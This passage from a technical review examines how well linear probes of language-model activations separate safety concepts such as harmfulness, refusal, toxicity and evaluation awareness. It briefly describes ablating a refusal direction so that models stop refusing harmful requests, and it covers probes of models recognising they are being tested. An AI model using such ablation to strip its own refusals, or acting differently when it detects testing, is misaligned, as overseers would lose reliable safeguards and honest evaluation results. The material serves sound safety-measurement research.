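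Another possible remedy is to centre the scores by subtracting each row's average. Xu and colleagues tried this with nine symptoms as traits and their five judging procedures as methods. Before centring, the average correlation was 0.738 between scores for the same symptom under different procedures, and 0.309 between scores for different symptoms under the same procedure. After centring on each participant's mean, these fell to 0.620 and −0.069. One plausible reason is that a long, detailed interview offers evidence about every symptom, which raises all of a participant's scores together, and centring removes that shared increase.

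For prompts, the scores might rise together because a request looks generally alarming. Centring removes this common rise, but it also makes the average correlation between scores negative. If nine equally variable scores must sum to zero, their correlations average −1/8, whatever they measure, and with three scores the average is −1/2. Xu and colleagues warn that their negative value should be interpreted with this effect in mind. With only a few safety concepts, centring could make three copies of one noisy probe appear to measure opposing concepts, so working within cells is safer.

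### Comparing scores and comparing directions

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 when the directions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. However, discriminant validity is about the probes' scores, and the correlation between those scores also depends on how activations vary from prompt to prompt.

Let the scores be $s_1 = w_1 \cdot h + b_1$ and $s_2 = w_2 \cdot h + b_2$. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations, a table of how much each coordinate varies across prompts and how much each pair of coordinates varies together. The variance of the first score is $w_1^\top \Sigma w_1$, the variance of the second is $w_2^\top \Sigma w_2$, and their covariance is $w_1^\top \Sigma w_2$. The constants drop out, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change how it varies. The correlation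 is therefore

$$r = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}.$$

Removing $\Sigma$ from the formula gives the cosine. The cosine is guaranteed to equal the correlation only when all coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated. Using the average covariance within the four harm-and-refusal cells as $\Sigma$ gives a pooled within-cell correlation.

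Two probes can have orthogonal weight vectors and still produce highly correlated scores. For example, one probe might read only coordinate 1 of the activations and the other only coordinate 2, so $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (0, 1)$ and their cosine is 0. If both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, the scores correlate at 0.8 because the coordinates vary together.

In the second example, $w_1 = (1, 0.1)$ and $w_2 = (1, -0.1)$. The directions nearly coincide, with a cosine of 0.99/1.01 = 0.98. Suppose the coordinates vary independently, with variances of 1 and 100. The covariance of the scores is then 1×1 − 0.1×0.1×100 = 0, so their correlation is also 0. The second coordinate has small weights, but its variance is so large that its negative contribution to the covariance cancels the first coordinate's positive contribution.

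Very large coordinates do occur in residual streams. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared the safety directions of a base model and its successor and found raw cosines from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which part of the data was used. A few coordinates with very large values dominated the result, so the paper divided each coordinate by its standard deviation before comparing the directions. In the second example above, this scaling turns the weights into (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the cosine becomes 0, which matches the correlation. The scaling doesn't help in the first example, where the variances are already equal and the problem is that the coordinates are correlated.

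Scores are also preferable to weights for a more general reason. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that, under certain conditions, two models with identical outputs can differ in their final-layer activations only by an invertible linear map and a shift. A researcher can adjust a linear probe for such a change so that every input keeps its score. The correlation between two probes' scores then stays the same, but the cosine between their weights generally changes, because it depends partly on coordinates that the model's outputs don't determine.

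In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested the two measures on probes for true and false statements in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained each probe on one kind of statement, such as definitions or empirical facts, and tested it on the others. The formula for $r$, which they call the Mahalanobis cosine, explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. A probe trained on definitions separated true from false empirical statements with an AUROC of 0.99, even though the ordinary cosine between the definitional and empirical probes was close to zero. The activations had 8,192 coordinates but varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions, so noise in the probes' weights along the other directions could hide their agreement. A low ordinary cosine is therefore poor evidence that two safety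 probes measure different things.

The cosine still matters for steering. Adding $w_1$ to an activation raises the second score by $w_1 \cdot w_2$. In the first example that product is 0, so steering along one direction leaves the other score unchanged at that layer, even though the two scores correlate at 0.8 on ordinary prompts. (Later layers may still mix them.)

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that adding a constant to every activation can ruin the cosine similarity between two columns of scores (rather than two sets of weights), but does not affect their Pearson correlation. Subtracting each column's mean first makes the two measures identical.

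### Directions that share a baseline

Two difference-of-means directions can look related simply because they share a comparison class. No cited paper makes this argument, but it needs only school geometry. Suppose a researcher finds the mean activation $a$ of harmful prompts, $b$ of toxic prompts and $c$ of neutral prompts. The two directions are $v_1 = a - c$ and $v_2 = b - c$. Suppose also that the three means are all the same distance $d$ apart, so that harmful and toxic prompts are no more alike than either is to neutral ones. Since $v_1 - v_2 = a - b$,

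$$d^2 = |v_1 - v_2|^2 = d^2 + d^2 - 2\, v_1 \cdot v_2,$$

so $v_1 \cdot v_2 = d^2/2$. Dividing by the lengths of the two directions gives a cosine of 0.5. The three means are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and two sides of such a triangle always meet at 60°.

If activations vary equally in every direction within each class, the two scores will also correlate at 0.5 within classes. Measuring both directions from the centre of the triangle would give an angle of 120° and a cosine of −0.5, even though the model is the same. When two concepts share a baseline, 0.5 is therefore a better starting expectation than 0.

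Drawing a separate sample of neutral prompts for each direction barely helps, because the samples will have almost the same mean. It is better to give each concept its own contrast, for example by comparing harmful requests with harmless near-copies, and insulting sentences with polite versions of them.

In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) built vectors for six occupational roles, including a corporate lawyer and a law professor, by subtracting the model's activations under its default prompt from its activations under each role's prompt. Between 36% and 84% of each vector's squared length lay along a direction that all six shared. If the six roles and the default were all equally far apart, the direction of the six vectors' average would account for 7/12, or 58%, of each one's squared length. Subtracting the same baseline from every role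 could therefore be enough to produce a shared part of about this size.

They also compared vectors for the same role built from different sets of questions, which is close to the logic of the matrix. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average cosine was 0.79 between same-role vectors and 0.37 between different-role vectors. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 0.77 and 0.55. All the vectors had the same baseline, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than how far either is from zero.

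The Llama vectors were stable and distinguishable, but steering with them raised the share of answers that fully expressed the role by at most 7.0 percentage points, compared with 22.8 for Qwen. A weak steering effect may mean either that the direction is wrong or that the model is hard to steer with the chosen procedure.

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much the conclusion can depend on the kind of direction. It studied six properties related to how models monitor their own work. One common component explained 68% to 97% of the variation among the differences of means, and the paper interprets this component as a signal that someone has modified the prompt. The weights of probes trained for the same six properties were almost at right angles, with average cosines below 0.06, and the paper takes this to confirm that the properties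 are independent. The cosines are not enough to establish this, because Ying and colleagues found that probes with near-zero cosines can transfer almost perfectly. Correlations between the probes' scores are also needed.

### Reading a matrix

The matrix below is invented. It covers three concepts, each measured by a probe and by human raters on the same set of prompts and replies. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

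| | Harm, probe | Refusal, probe | Toxicity, probe | Harm, human | Refusal, human | Toxicity, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, probe | (0.95) | | | | | |
| Refusal, probe | 0.88 | (0.94) | | | | |
| Toxicity, probe | 0.46 | 0.43 | (0.93) | | | |
| Harm, human | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.38 | (0.85) | | |
| Refusal, human | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.62 | (0.92) | |
| Toxicity, human | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.28 | (0.84) |

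Each probe agrees reasonably well with human ratings of its own concept (0.74, 0.66 and 0.71), so all three pass the convergence test. A paper that reported only these values could present the refusal probe as a success.

The next test compares each concept's correlation across methods with the correlations between pairs that share neither concept nor method. Toxicity passes easily, since its correlation is 0.71 and the highest correlation it is compared with is 0.38. Harmfulness only just passes, at 0.74 against 0.72. Refusal fails because the refusal probe correlates at 0.66 with human ratings of refusal but at 0.72 with human ratings of harm.

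The problem is clearer when comparing concepts measured by the same method. The harmfulness and refusal probes correlate at 0.88, which is higher than either probe's agreement with humans on its own concept. Toxicity passes this test, as it did before. The concepts meet the last criterion, a consistent pattern of correlations across methods, because harmfulness and refusal are always the most correlated pair and refusal and toxicity are always the least correlated.

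Unreliable human ratings don't explain the failure. Correcting for unreliability raises the refusal probe's correlation with rated refusal to 0.71, but it also raises the probe's correlation with rated harm to 0.81. The corrected correlation between harm and refusal is 0.70 for the human ratings and 0.93 for the probes. The ratings and probe scores cover the same prompts, so the mixture of prompts can't explain this difference. Either the refusal probe mainly measures harmfulness, or both probes pick up the same signal, one that human raters don't respond to.

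A sensible next step is to retrain the refusal probe on whether the model actually refused, using many harmful prompts that it answered and harmless prompts that it refused. If the probe's correlation with rated refusal then rose well above its correlation with rated harm, the original training data probably caused the overlap. If it didn't, the activations at that layer and token may not contain a separate refusal signal that a linear probe can find.

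A third method would also help with fitting a factor model. With three traits and two methods, the model has 16 loadings and factor correlations to estimate, but the six measures give only 15 correlations. The comparisons above need neither such a model nor a fixed cutoff. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that there is no principled value at which a correlation becomes a violation. Within a matrix, researchers can at least check whether a probe correlates more strongly with another measure of its own concept than with measures of neighbouring concepts.

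### Are prompts a population?

One objection is that prompts aren't a natural population. A psychologist can hope to generalise from a sample of adults to adults in general, but a safety researcher writes or collects the prompts and so partly determines the correlations. The perfect probes above could correlate at 0, 0.8 or 0.96, depending on how many prompts the researcher put in each cell.

The data from Xu and colleagues suggest that the problem can be large. On average, different symptoms correlated at 0.51 in the Chinese-language interviews and 0.05 in the English-language ones. The two groups also differed in source and in the clinical questionnaire used, so language may not be the cause. But two researchers who each had only one of these groups would have reached very different conclusions about how separable the symptoms are.

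The objection holds for any single overall correlation, but how much it matters depends on the question. A company that wants to know how often two alarms will go off together should calculate the correlation on its own traffic, which is the relevant population. A researcher who wants to know whether two probes measure different things can deliberately fill the four cells evenly, just as an experimenter assigns treatments instead of waiting for them to occur. Cell averages and within-cell correlations don't depend on how many prompts each cell holds, but they do depend on the kind of prompts. Repeating the analysis on sets from different sources would show how much the kind of prompt matters.

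A hundred prompts written from one template share most of their wording, so they carry less information than a hundred prompts written separately. Researchers should therefore resample whole templates rather than individual prompts when they estimate the uncertainty in a correlation.

Another option is to treat models as the people being tested. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, and found that models that scored better on refusing harmful requests tended to score worse on over-refusal. This correlation across models doesn't show whether any one model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, just as a correlation between height and income across countries doesn't show whether taller people earn more within a country.

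### Matrices that researchers have already built

Most matrices for language models concern the models' answers. An early example is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), which compared two personality questionnaires and required each trait's scores on the two to correlate at 0.60 or more. The model filled in both about itself, so the two methods were not very different.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reports how often each criterion was met when models played characters with set personalities. Across 360 tests, 99% met the convergence criterion, but only 79% passed the comparison with pairs that shared neither trait nor method, 71% passed the comparison with pairs that shared a method, and 68% passed all three. A study that checked only convergence would have missed almost all of the failures.

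The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues studied are the closest to this report's concepts, since they include refusal, over-refusal and bias. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted a high correlation about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the other refusal benchmarks. Tests of racial and gender bias from the same benchmark agreed more than tests of gender bias from different benchmarks. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. These are the method effects that Campbell and Fiske found in people, though Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of the general ability that makes some models better at almost everything.

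The evidence on refusal and over-refusal is harder to interpret. Two separate traits predicted models' answers to these benchmarks better than one shared trait did, and the gap was larger than for any other pair of concepts. But both benchmarks may measure a single readiness to refuse, which would raise one score and lower the other. The one-trait model can't represent that inverse relationship, so it could fit worse even if there were only one trait.

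*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) suggests a related way to check whether a benchmark of harmful requests measures a single tendency. If it does, two models with the same overall tendency to refuse should respond to any given request in the same way. Systematic differences would suggest that the total score combines several constructs. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) sets out a more general theory in which an observed change in a model's answers is the sum of a trait effect, a method effect and random error. Paraphrasing or translating the questions counts as a change of method.

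A matrix can also be misread if agreement across the traits of a single post is taken as evidence that two methods measure the same traits. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) scored 5,001 Reddit posts on 26 psychological traits by two methods. Scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 across posts, but the 26 scores for a single post correlated at 0.71 on average between methods. The paper concludes that the methods capture the same constructs with different calibrations, but a steady difference in calibration can't explain the 0.06, because shifting or stretching all the scores on a trait leaves its correlation unchanged. The 0.71 could arise if both methods gave almost every post the same typical profile, with some traits always high and others always low. For safety probes, too, the useful correlations are those computed across prompts for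 one pair of measures at a time.

No published study appears to have reported a complete matrix for activation probes of refusal, harmfulness, toxicity and social bias. Bajwa and Poesio's grid of five types of probe and three behaviours comes close, but it covers deception, sycophancy and high stakes, and it tests each probe only on data for its own behaviour. It therefore gives no correlations between, for example, deception scores and sycophancy scores on the same conversations. Running all fifteen probes on the same set of conversations would have provided these correlations, and human ratings of those conversations would have added a method that doesn't depend on the probes' training data.

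## Can an accurate probe be tracking something else?

A toxicity probe could rank every toxic comment above every harmless one and still give extra points to any comment that mentions Muslims. Klein proves the general point with two invented scores. Let $T$ be 1 for a toxic comment and 0 for a harmless one, and let $N$ be 1 if the comment mentions Muslims and 0 if it doesn't. Klein calls $N$ a nuisance, meaning an attribute that is distinct from the target but may occur together with it. The scores are

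$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

If α is 0.5, toxic comments score 1 or 1.5 on $s_2$ and harmless ones score 0 or 0.5. Both scores rank every toxic comment above every harmless one, so both have an AUROC of 1. But adding a neutral mention of Muslims to a comment raises $s_2$ by 0.5 and doesn't change $s_1$.

To check whether a probe's accuracy is misleading, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks, in which the researcher also trains the probe on randomly shuffled labels and reports how much better it does on the real ones. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) ran a similar check on a probe for malicious instructions hidden in what an AI agent reads. When trained on shuffled labels, the probe fitted them perfectly but scored only 0.492 on the real test labels, so memorisation alone doesn't explain its usual AUROC of 0.998. This control wouldn't catch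 $s_2$, though, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between toxicity and mentions of Muslims, which may be a real pattern in both the training and the test data.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed that probes can rely on an unwanted attribute when the training data tie it to the target. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe on an image-recognition network to detect horses, collected horse-free pictures that it wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe with those pictures in place of horses. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this way, without any examples of their concept, averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. In a separate test, replacing the pictures' backgrounds cut the accuracy of ordinary probes from 83% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%, presumably because the probes had learned a good deal about the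 backgrounds.

### Measuring the nuisance

Klein's measures are easiest to see on invented scores. Suppose that 90% of toxic comments mention Muslims and 10% of harmless ones do:

| Score | AUROC | Leakage | Conflict AUROC | Nuisance shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $T + 0.5N$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $T + 1.5N$ | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Leakage measures how well the probe's score separates comments that mention Muslims from those that don't when toxicity is held fixed. The researcher computes one AUROC among toxic comments and another among harmless ones, then averages their distances from 0.5. Leakage therefore runs from 0 to 0.5.

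Conflict AUROC uses only the comments whose target and nuisance labels differ, here toxic comments that don't mention Muslims and harmless comments that do. The last score in the table ranks all of these harmless comments above all of these toxic ones. Its ordinary AUROC is still 0.99, because such pairs make up only 1 in 100 of all pairs of a toxic and a harmless comment.

To measure the nuisance shift, Klein edited the text so that only the nuisance changed, then divided the average change in the score by the average gap between the two target classes. A shift of 1 means the edit moved the score as far as going from harmless to toxic would. Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much the score moves when nothing relevant changes.

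No single measure is enough. Conflict AUROC does not detect the milder contamination in $T + 0.5N$, and leakage does not distinguish between the two contaminated scores. Conflict AUROC would also be perfect for a score equal to $-N$, whose only information about toxicity comes from the link between toxicity and the nuisance.

### Equally accurate probes that measure different mixtures

Klein applied these measures to two chat models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma. For each setting and model, 70 linear readouts differed in layer, fitting method and strength of regularisation (how strongly the fitting shrinks the weights). Klein resampled the training data so that the nuisance agreed with the target in 90% of examples, then compared the readouts whose AUROCs were statistically equivalent to the best:

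| Target | Nuisance | Best AUROC (Qwen, Gemma) | Nuisance shift, Qwen | Nuisance shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse, from a biography | Gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation, such as "not" | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
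| Negative product review | First person, such as "I" | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

For some of the restaurant probes, rewriting only the reviewer's opinion of the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the opposite verdict. In the biographies, 65 Qwen readouts were equally accurate, but the most sensitive to gender was more than four times as sensitive as the least.

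Readouts with a higher AUROC didn't reliably have a smaller nuisance shift either. Among reasonably accurate readouts, the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, depending on the setting and model. Checking that a score responds to its own concept doesn't help much. The most accurate restaurant readouts all responded to edits of the service opinion by about the right amount (0.84 to 1.19), but their response to edits of the food opinion ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

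In the product reviews, the readouts picked up whatever the training sample tied to the target, whether or not the two go together in ordinary reviews. Negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person reference is about equally common in both. Yet with the same artificial correlation in the training data, the typical shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

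The edits are the weakest part of this evidence. People wrote the restaurant edits, a language model produced the others, and two language models judged whether each edit had changed only the nuisance. The two models' agreement was only poor to moderate. Klein used only the edits that both accepted, which were 41% of the restaurant edits and 93% of the biography edits. On the restaurant reviews, where human labels exist, 94% of the accepted pairs were correct. The ranking of the readouts barely changed when Klein included the rejected edits, so the comparison between probes is more reliable than the exact size of any shift.

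### Toxicity and the mention of a group

None of those settings involves a safety concept, but Klein also tested toxicity, using online comments. The nuisance variable was whether a comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people, and it again matched the toxicity label in 90% of the training examples.

The most accurate toxicity readouts tended to score non-toxic comments that mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people above toxic comments that mentioned neither. In such pairs, the non-toxic comment got the higher score 57% to 71% of the time (conflict AUROCs of 0.35 to 0.41 for Qwen and 0.29 to 0.43 for Gemma). Ordinary testing would have missed this, because the same readouts had AUROCs of about 0.93 on it.

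Even 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that only checks whether a comment mentions the groups has an AUROC of 0.90 if 90% of toxic comments and 10% of non-toxic ones mention them. When Klein trained and tested the readouts on data without this correlation between mentions and toxicity, the best AUROCs were 0.829 and 0.839.

Klein reports this setting only in an appendix because the edits mostly failed. The edits replaced words for Muslims or LGBTQ people with "Christian" or "straight", and in other comments replaced "Christian" with "Muslim". Only 13% of the swaps in one direction and 29% in the other were accepted by both judges. Changing the group often changes the claim, as in Klein's example of a baker who "discriminated against the gay couple". The judges also disagreed about whether the swaps changed the toxicity. In the larger set, one judge found it unchanged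 in 45% of cases and the other in nearly all, so the group mentioned may not always be separable from a sentence's toxicity.

The nuisance shifts of 0.24 to 0.50 in this setting therefore come from a small and probably unusual set of comments. The reversed ranking doesn't have this weakness, because conflict AUROC uses real comments with human labels and needs no edits. However, the reversal depends on a strong correlation between toxicity and mention. When they agreed in 70% of comments instead of 90%, the conflict AUROCs rose to between 0.64 and 0.71, so the ranking was no longer reversed, although mentioning one of the groups still raised the scores.

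Classifiers that read only text have a similar fault. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) found that all the hate-speech classifiers it tested gave higher scores to neutral mentions of gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to mentions of women and disabled people. The classifier trained specifically to reduce bias had the largest distortion. A toxicity probe with this fault would correlate with a bias probe that responds to the mere mention of a group, even if neither probe measured the concept it was named for.

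### What reduces the nuisance, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to balance the training data so that the nuisance is equally common in both target classes. This removed most of the shift in the biographies and product reviews, leaving it within 0.08 of zero, and lowered the best AUROCs there by at most 0.011. On toxicity, the shift for Qwen dropped to between 0.04 and 0.08, and the AUROC fell by 0.10. Much of that fall isn't a real loss, because detecting the mention of a group had raised the readouts' scores on the correlated test.

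Balancing worked less well on the restaurant reviews. The average shift for Qwen was still as high as 0.28, and individual scores often moved by more than the average suggests, because increases and decreases cancelled out. The remaining shifts seem to occur partly because the directions for service and food had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, so a readout of one picks up some of the other even when the data is balanced.

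Concept erasure removes the nuisance concept from the activations before the probe is trained. To remove food opinion from a service probe, Klein took the difference of means between reviews with good food and bad food, once among the service-positive reviews and once among the service-negative ones, then removed both directions from every activation and fitted an ordinary logistic probe. Computing the difference within each class matters because food and service opinions go together, so a food direction computed across all the reviews would also contain some of the service opinion.

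Erasure can also remove part of the target. If the target and nuisance directions have a cosine of 0.83, projecting out the nuisance leaves only 56% of the target direction's length. But the loss of accuracy was small in the main settings. On biographies with Qwen, erasure cut the shift from 0.22 to 0.07 and left the AUROC statistically equivalent. On toxicity, it cut the shift only from 0.40 to 0.28 and lowered the AUROC by 0.049. Some nuisance remained in most cases, perhaps because the training sample had few examples in which target and nuisance disagreed.

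A third option leaves the probes alone and changes how the researcher chooses among them. Klein compared choosing the most accurate readout on a development set with choosing the one with the highest conflict AUROC. The table gives the nuisance shift of the chosen Qwen readout after correlated training, with the change in test AUROC in brackets:

| Target and nuisance | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by conflict AUROC | Same, with erased probes available |
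|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 | 0.54 (−0.012) | 0.34 (−0.007) |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22 | 0.13 (−0.001) | 0.03 (−0.002) |
| Sentiment, negation | 0.04 | 0.04 (0.000) | 0.00 (0.000) |
| Sentiment, first person | 0.17 | 0.11 (−0.002) | 0.07 (−0.002) |
| Toxicity, group mentioned | 0.43 | 0.33 (−0.018) | 0.15 (−0.034) |

For most of these pairs the improvement involves little trade-off, and choosing this way requires nuisance labels on the development data but no edited texts. All three remedies work only for a nuisance that the researcher has thought of and labelled. Klein also studied only linear readouts of two fairly small models, so SAE features and nonlinear probes could behave differently.

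### Requests that only sound harmful

A harmfulness probe could easily be tracking alarming language instead of harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary instructions, and the probes were nearly perfect on data similar to their training data. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95% accuracy.

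Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content with something harmless but kept the rest of the wording, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When the prompts were also paraphrased, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had relied heavily on how a request was phrased. The models themselves did better when asked directly, sorting malicious from ordinary prompts with at least 96% accuracy.

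Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. Their experiments don't quite establish this, because the training sets contained few if any harmless prompts phrased like the malicious ones. A probe could therefore rely on phrasing with little or no loss of training accuracy.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, from October 2026, used a harder training set. Its 450 prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal that includes both safe questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and unsafe ones such as "How can I kill a person?", so alarming words appear in both classes. For each of four base models (models without chat training), the probe was a logistic regression on the average activations of a prompt's last eight tokens at one layer. On kinds of XSTest prompt left out of training, the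 probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, so they were detecting something beyond the vocabulary.

The same probes were then tested on 2,474 prompts from other sources. They flagged 59% to 81% of the prompts labelled toxic and at most 3% of ordinary instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". But they also flagged 29% to 42% of 1,319 harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes separated these prompts from the toxic ones with AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier, so for one model the probe's advantage over the text classifier had almost disappeared.

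The range of 29% to 42% depends on the threshold, and the paper used the default of a 50% estimated probability of "unsafe". A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the new set, so scores don't mean the same thing across datasets. The labels are also uncertain, because they came from the second benchmark's moderation process, and some prompts labeled "benign" may deserve a flag. Even so, the lower AUROCs suggest that the probes partly respond to the appearance of harm.

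The XSTest labels also make it harder to compare harmfulness with refusal. They combine the two concepts, because "unsafe" means that a well-calibrated model should refuse the request.

### The same concept read in different ways

Alarming words and group names in the text can have an unwanted influence on a probe's score, and so can the way the researcher built the probe. This second influence corresponds to what Campbell and Fiske called method variance.

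The wording of the training prompts is one such influence. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions for "evaluation awareness", a model's apparent recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually compute such a direction as the difference in mean activations between prompts that announce a test and prompts that sound like ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and used every pair with the same tasks.

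Two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. Ying and colleagues found that a low cosine doesn't prove that two scores disagree, but here the conclusions disagreed as well. With one pair of framings, larger Qwen models appeared more aware of being tested (a correlation of 0.94 with log model size). Changing only the ordinary-use framing changed the correlation to −0.82. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, both within the range that Noël could produce by changing the wording.

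Noël also split the variance in the reported scores by source. The model being measured accounted for 0.8%, while details that published descriptions leave open, such as whether to drop blank tokens or which layers to search, accounted for 27.5%. Averaging over more wordings would have made comparisons between models much more reliable, but testing more tasks would hardly have helped. These shares come from only four models in one family, and they varied considerably when Noël repeated the analysis on two other families, though the model's share was small in all three.

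Noël also tested refusal directions, comparing them with directions built the same way but from shuffled labels, which removes their meaning. Across 11 combinations of model and concept, covering refusal and evaluation awareness, only three real directions beat the shuffled-label ones by two standard deviations. The test is harsh on refusal because scores near the maximum leave little room for a gap. More worryingly, word counts alone separated the harmful and harmless prompts in a standard refusal dataset with an AUROC of 0.993, and prompt length alone reached 0.799.

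A probe's results also depend on which tokens it reads. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested harmfulness probes on three chat models. The probes wrongly flagged 23% to 36% of XSTest's safe prompts when they read only the last token of the prompt, and all of them when Doda applied the probes to every token and kept the highest score. But a probe that reads only the last token can miss signs of harm that it would detect earlier in the prompt. In one of the six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a last-token probe performed near chance at all but the first few layers, so the paper also reported an average over all tokens. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that ordinary typos near the end of a message disturb a single-token probe much more than one that averages the last 16 tokens.

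Researchers often choose the layer by accuracy. Bajwa and Poesio, for instance, took the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC. Choosing by accuracy is sensible for detection, but this rule left the most nuisance in Klein's readouts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that later layers of their image network gave more accurate probes that matched the concept less well. Changing the layer also doesn't repair bad training data. Wang and colleagues found much the same failure on new data at the first, middle and last layers, and changing the type of classifier made little difference.

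The type of probe can change the result even when the data stay the same. Mishra and colleagues tested a monitor that compares activations at all layers with difference-of-means directions, and it had an AUROC of 0.65. Reading such a direction at one layer raised this to 0.741, and fitting the direction instead of subtracting means raised it to 0.806. The fitted direction can also be very different from the difference of means. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probe weights in two models had typical cosines of only 0.30 and 0.23 with a vector nearly identical to the difference of means. Which kind is better depends partly on the purpose, since the best direction for reading a concept is usually not the best for steering, according to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026).

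Researchers can't tell which kind of probe they have from the label "linear probe" alone. With 100 examples per class, Mishra and colleagues found that every regularisation setting they tried reached a cross-validated AUROC of about 1. With the strongest setting, the fitted probe was nearly identical to the difference of means.

Chance also affects what a probe learns. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found enough variation between random seeds, especially for nonlinear probes, that they recommend training many and keeping those that do best on validation data. A probe trained on few examples in many dimensions can be accurate even when its direction is mostly noise. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained probes on 32 pairs of examples in 2,048 dimensions, so it retrained each probe on resampled data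 and treated a direction as stable only if the average cosine exceeded 0.8.

Measurements of different concepts can look alike because they share a method or baseline, and two measurements of the same concept can also differ because they were made differently. The usual harmfulness and refusal directions are taken at different token positions, so a difference in their scores could come from the position as easily as from the concept.

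## Do harmfulness and refusal come apart inside the model?

Most work on this question starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations separately for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted the harmless mean from the harmful mean. Ablating the resulting direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

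These interventions established that something along the direction helps cause refusal and that removing it is enough to stop refusal, but they didn't identify what it is. If a model refuses because it internally represents a request as harmful, ablating a pure harmfulness direction would also stop refusals, and adding one would also produce them.

The training labels can't settle the question either. Let $\mu_{HR}$ be the mean activation of one of four groups of prompts at a given token, where $H$ is 1 for harmful prompts and $R$ is 1 for refused ones. The effect of harm with the response held fixed, and the effect of refusal with harm held fixed, are

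$$v_{\text{harm}} = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_{11}-\mu_{01})+(\mu_{10}-\mu_{00})\big], \qquad v_{\text{ref}} = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_{11}-\mu_{10})+(\mu_{01}-\mu_{00})\big].$$

Adding the harm and refusal parts gives $\mu_{11}-\mu_{00}$, which is the harmful-minus-harmless contrast in a model that refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one. The usual "refusal" direction therefore combines the two parts in unknown proportions. For example, if harm shifts the activation by (3, 0) and refusal shifts it by (0, 4), the researcher sees only the sum, (3, 4). The refusal part may not be a single direction either, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for different kinds of refusal.

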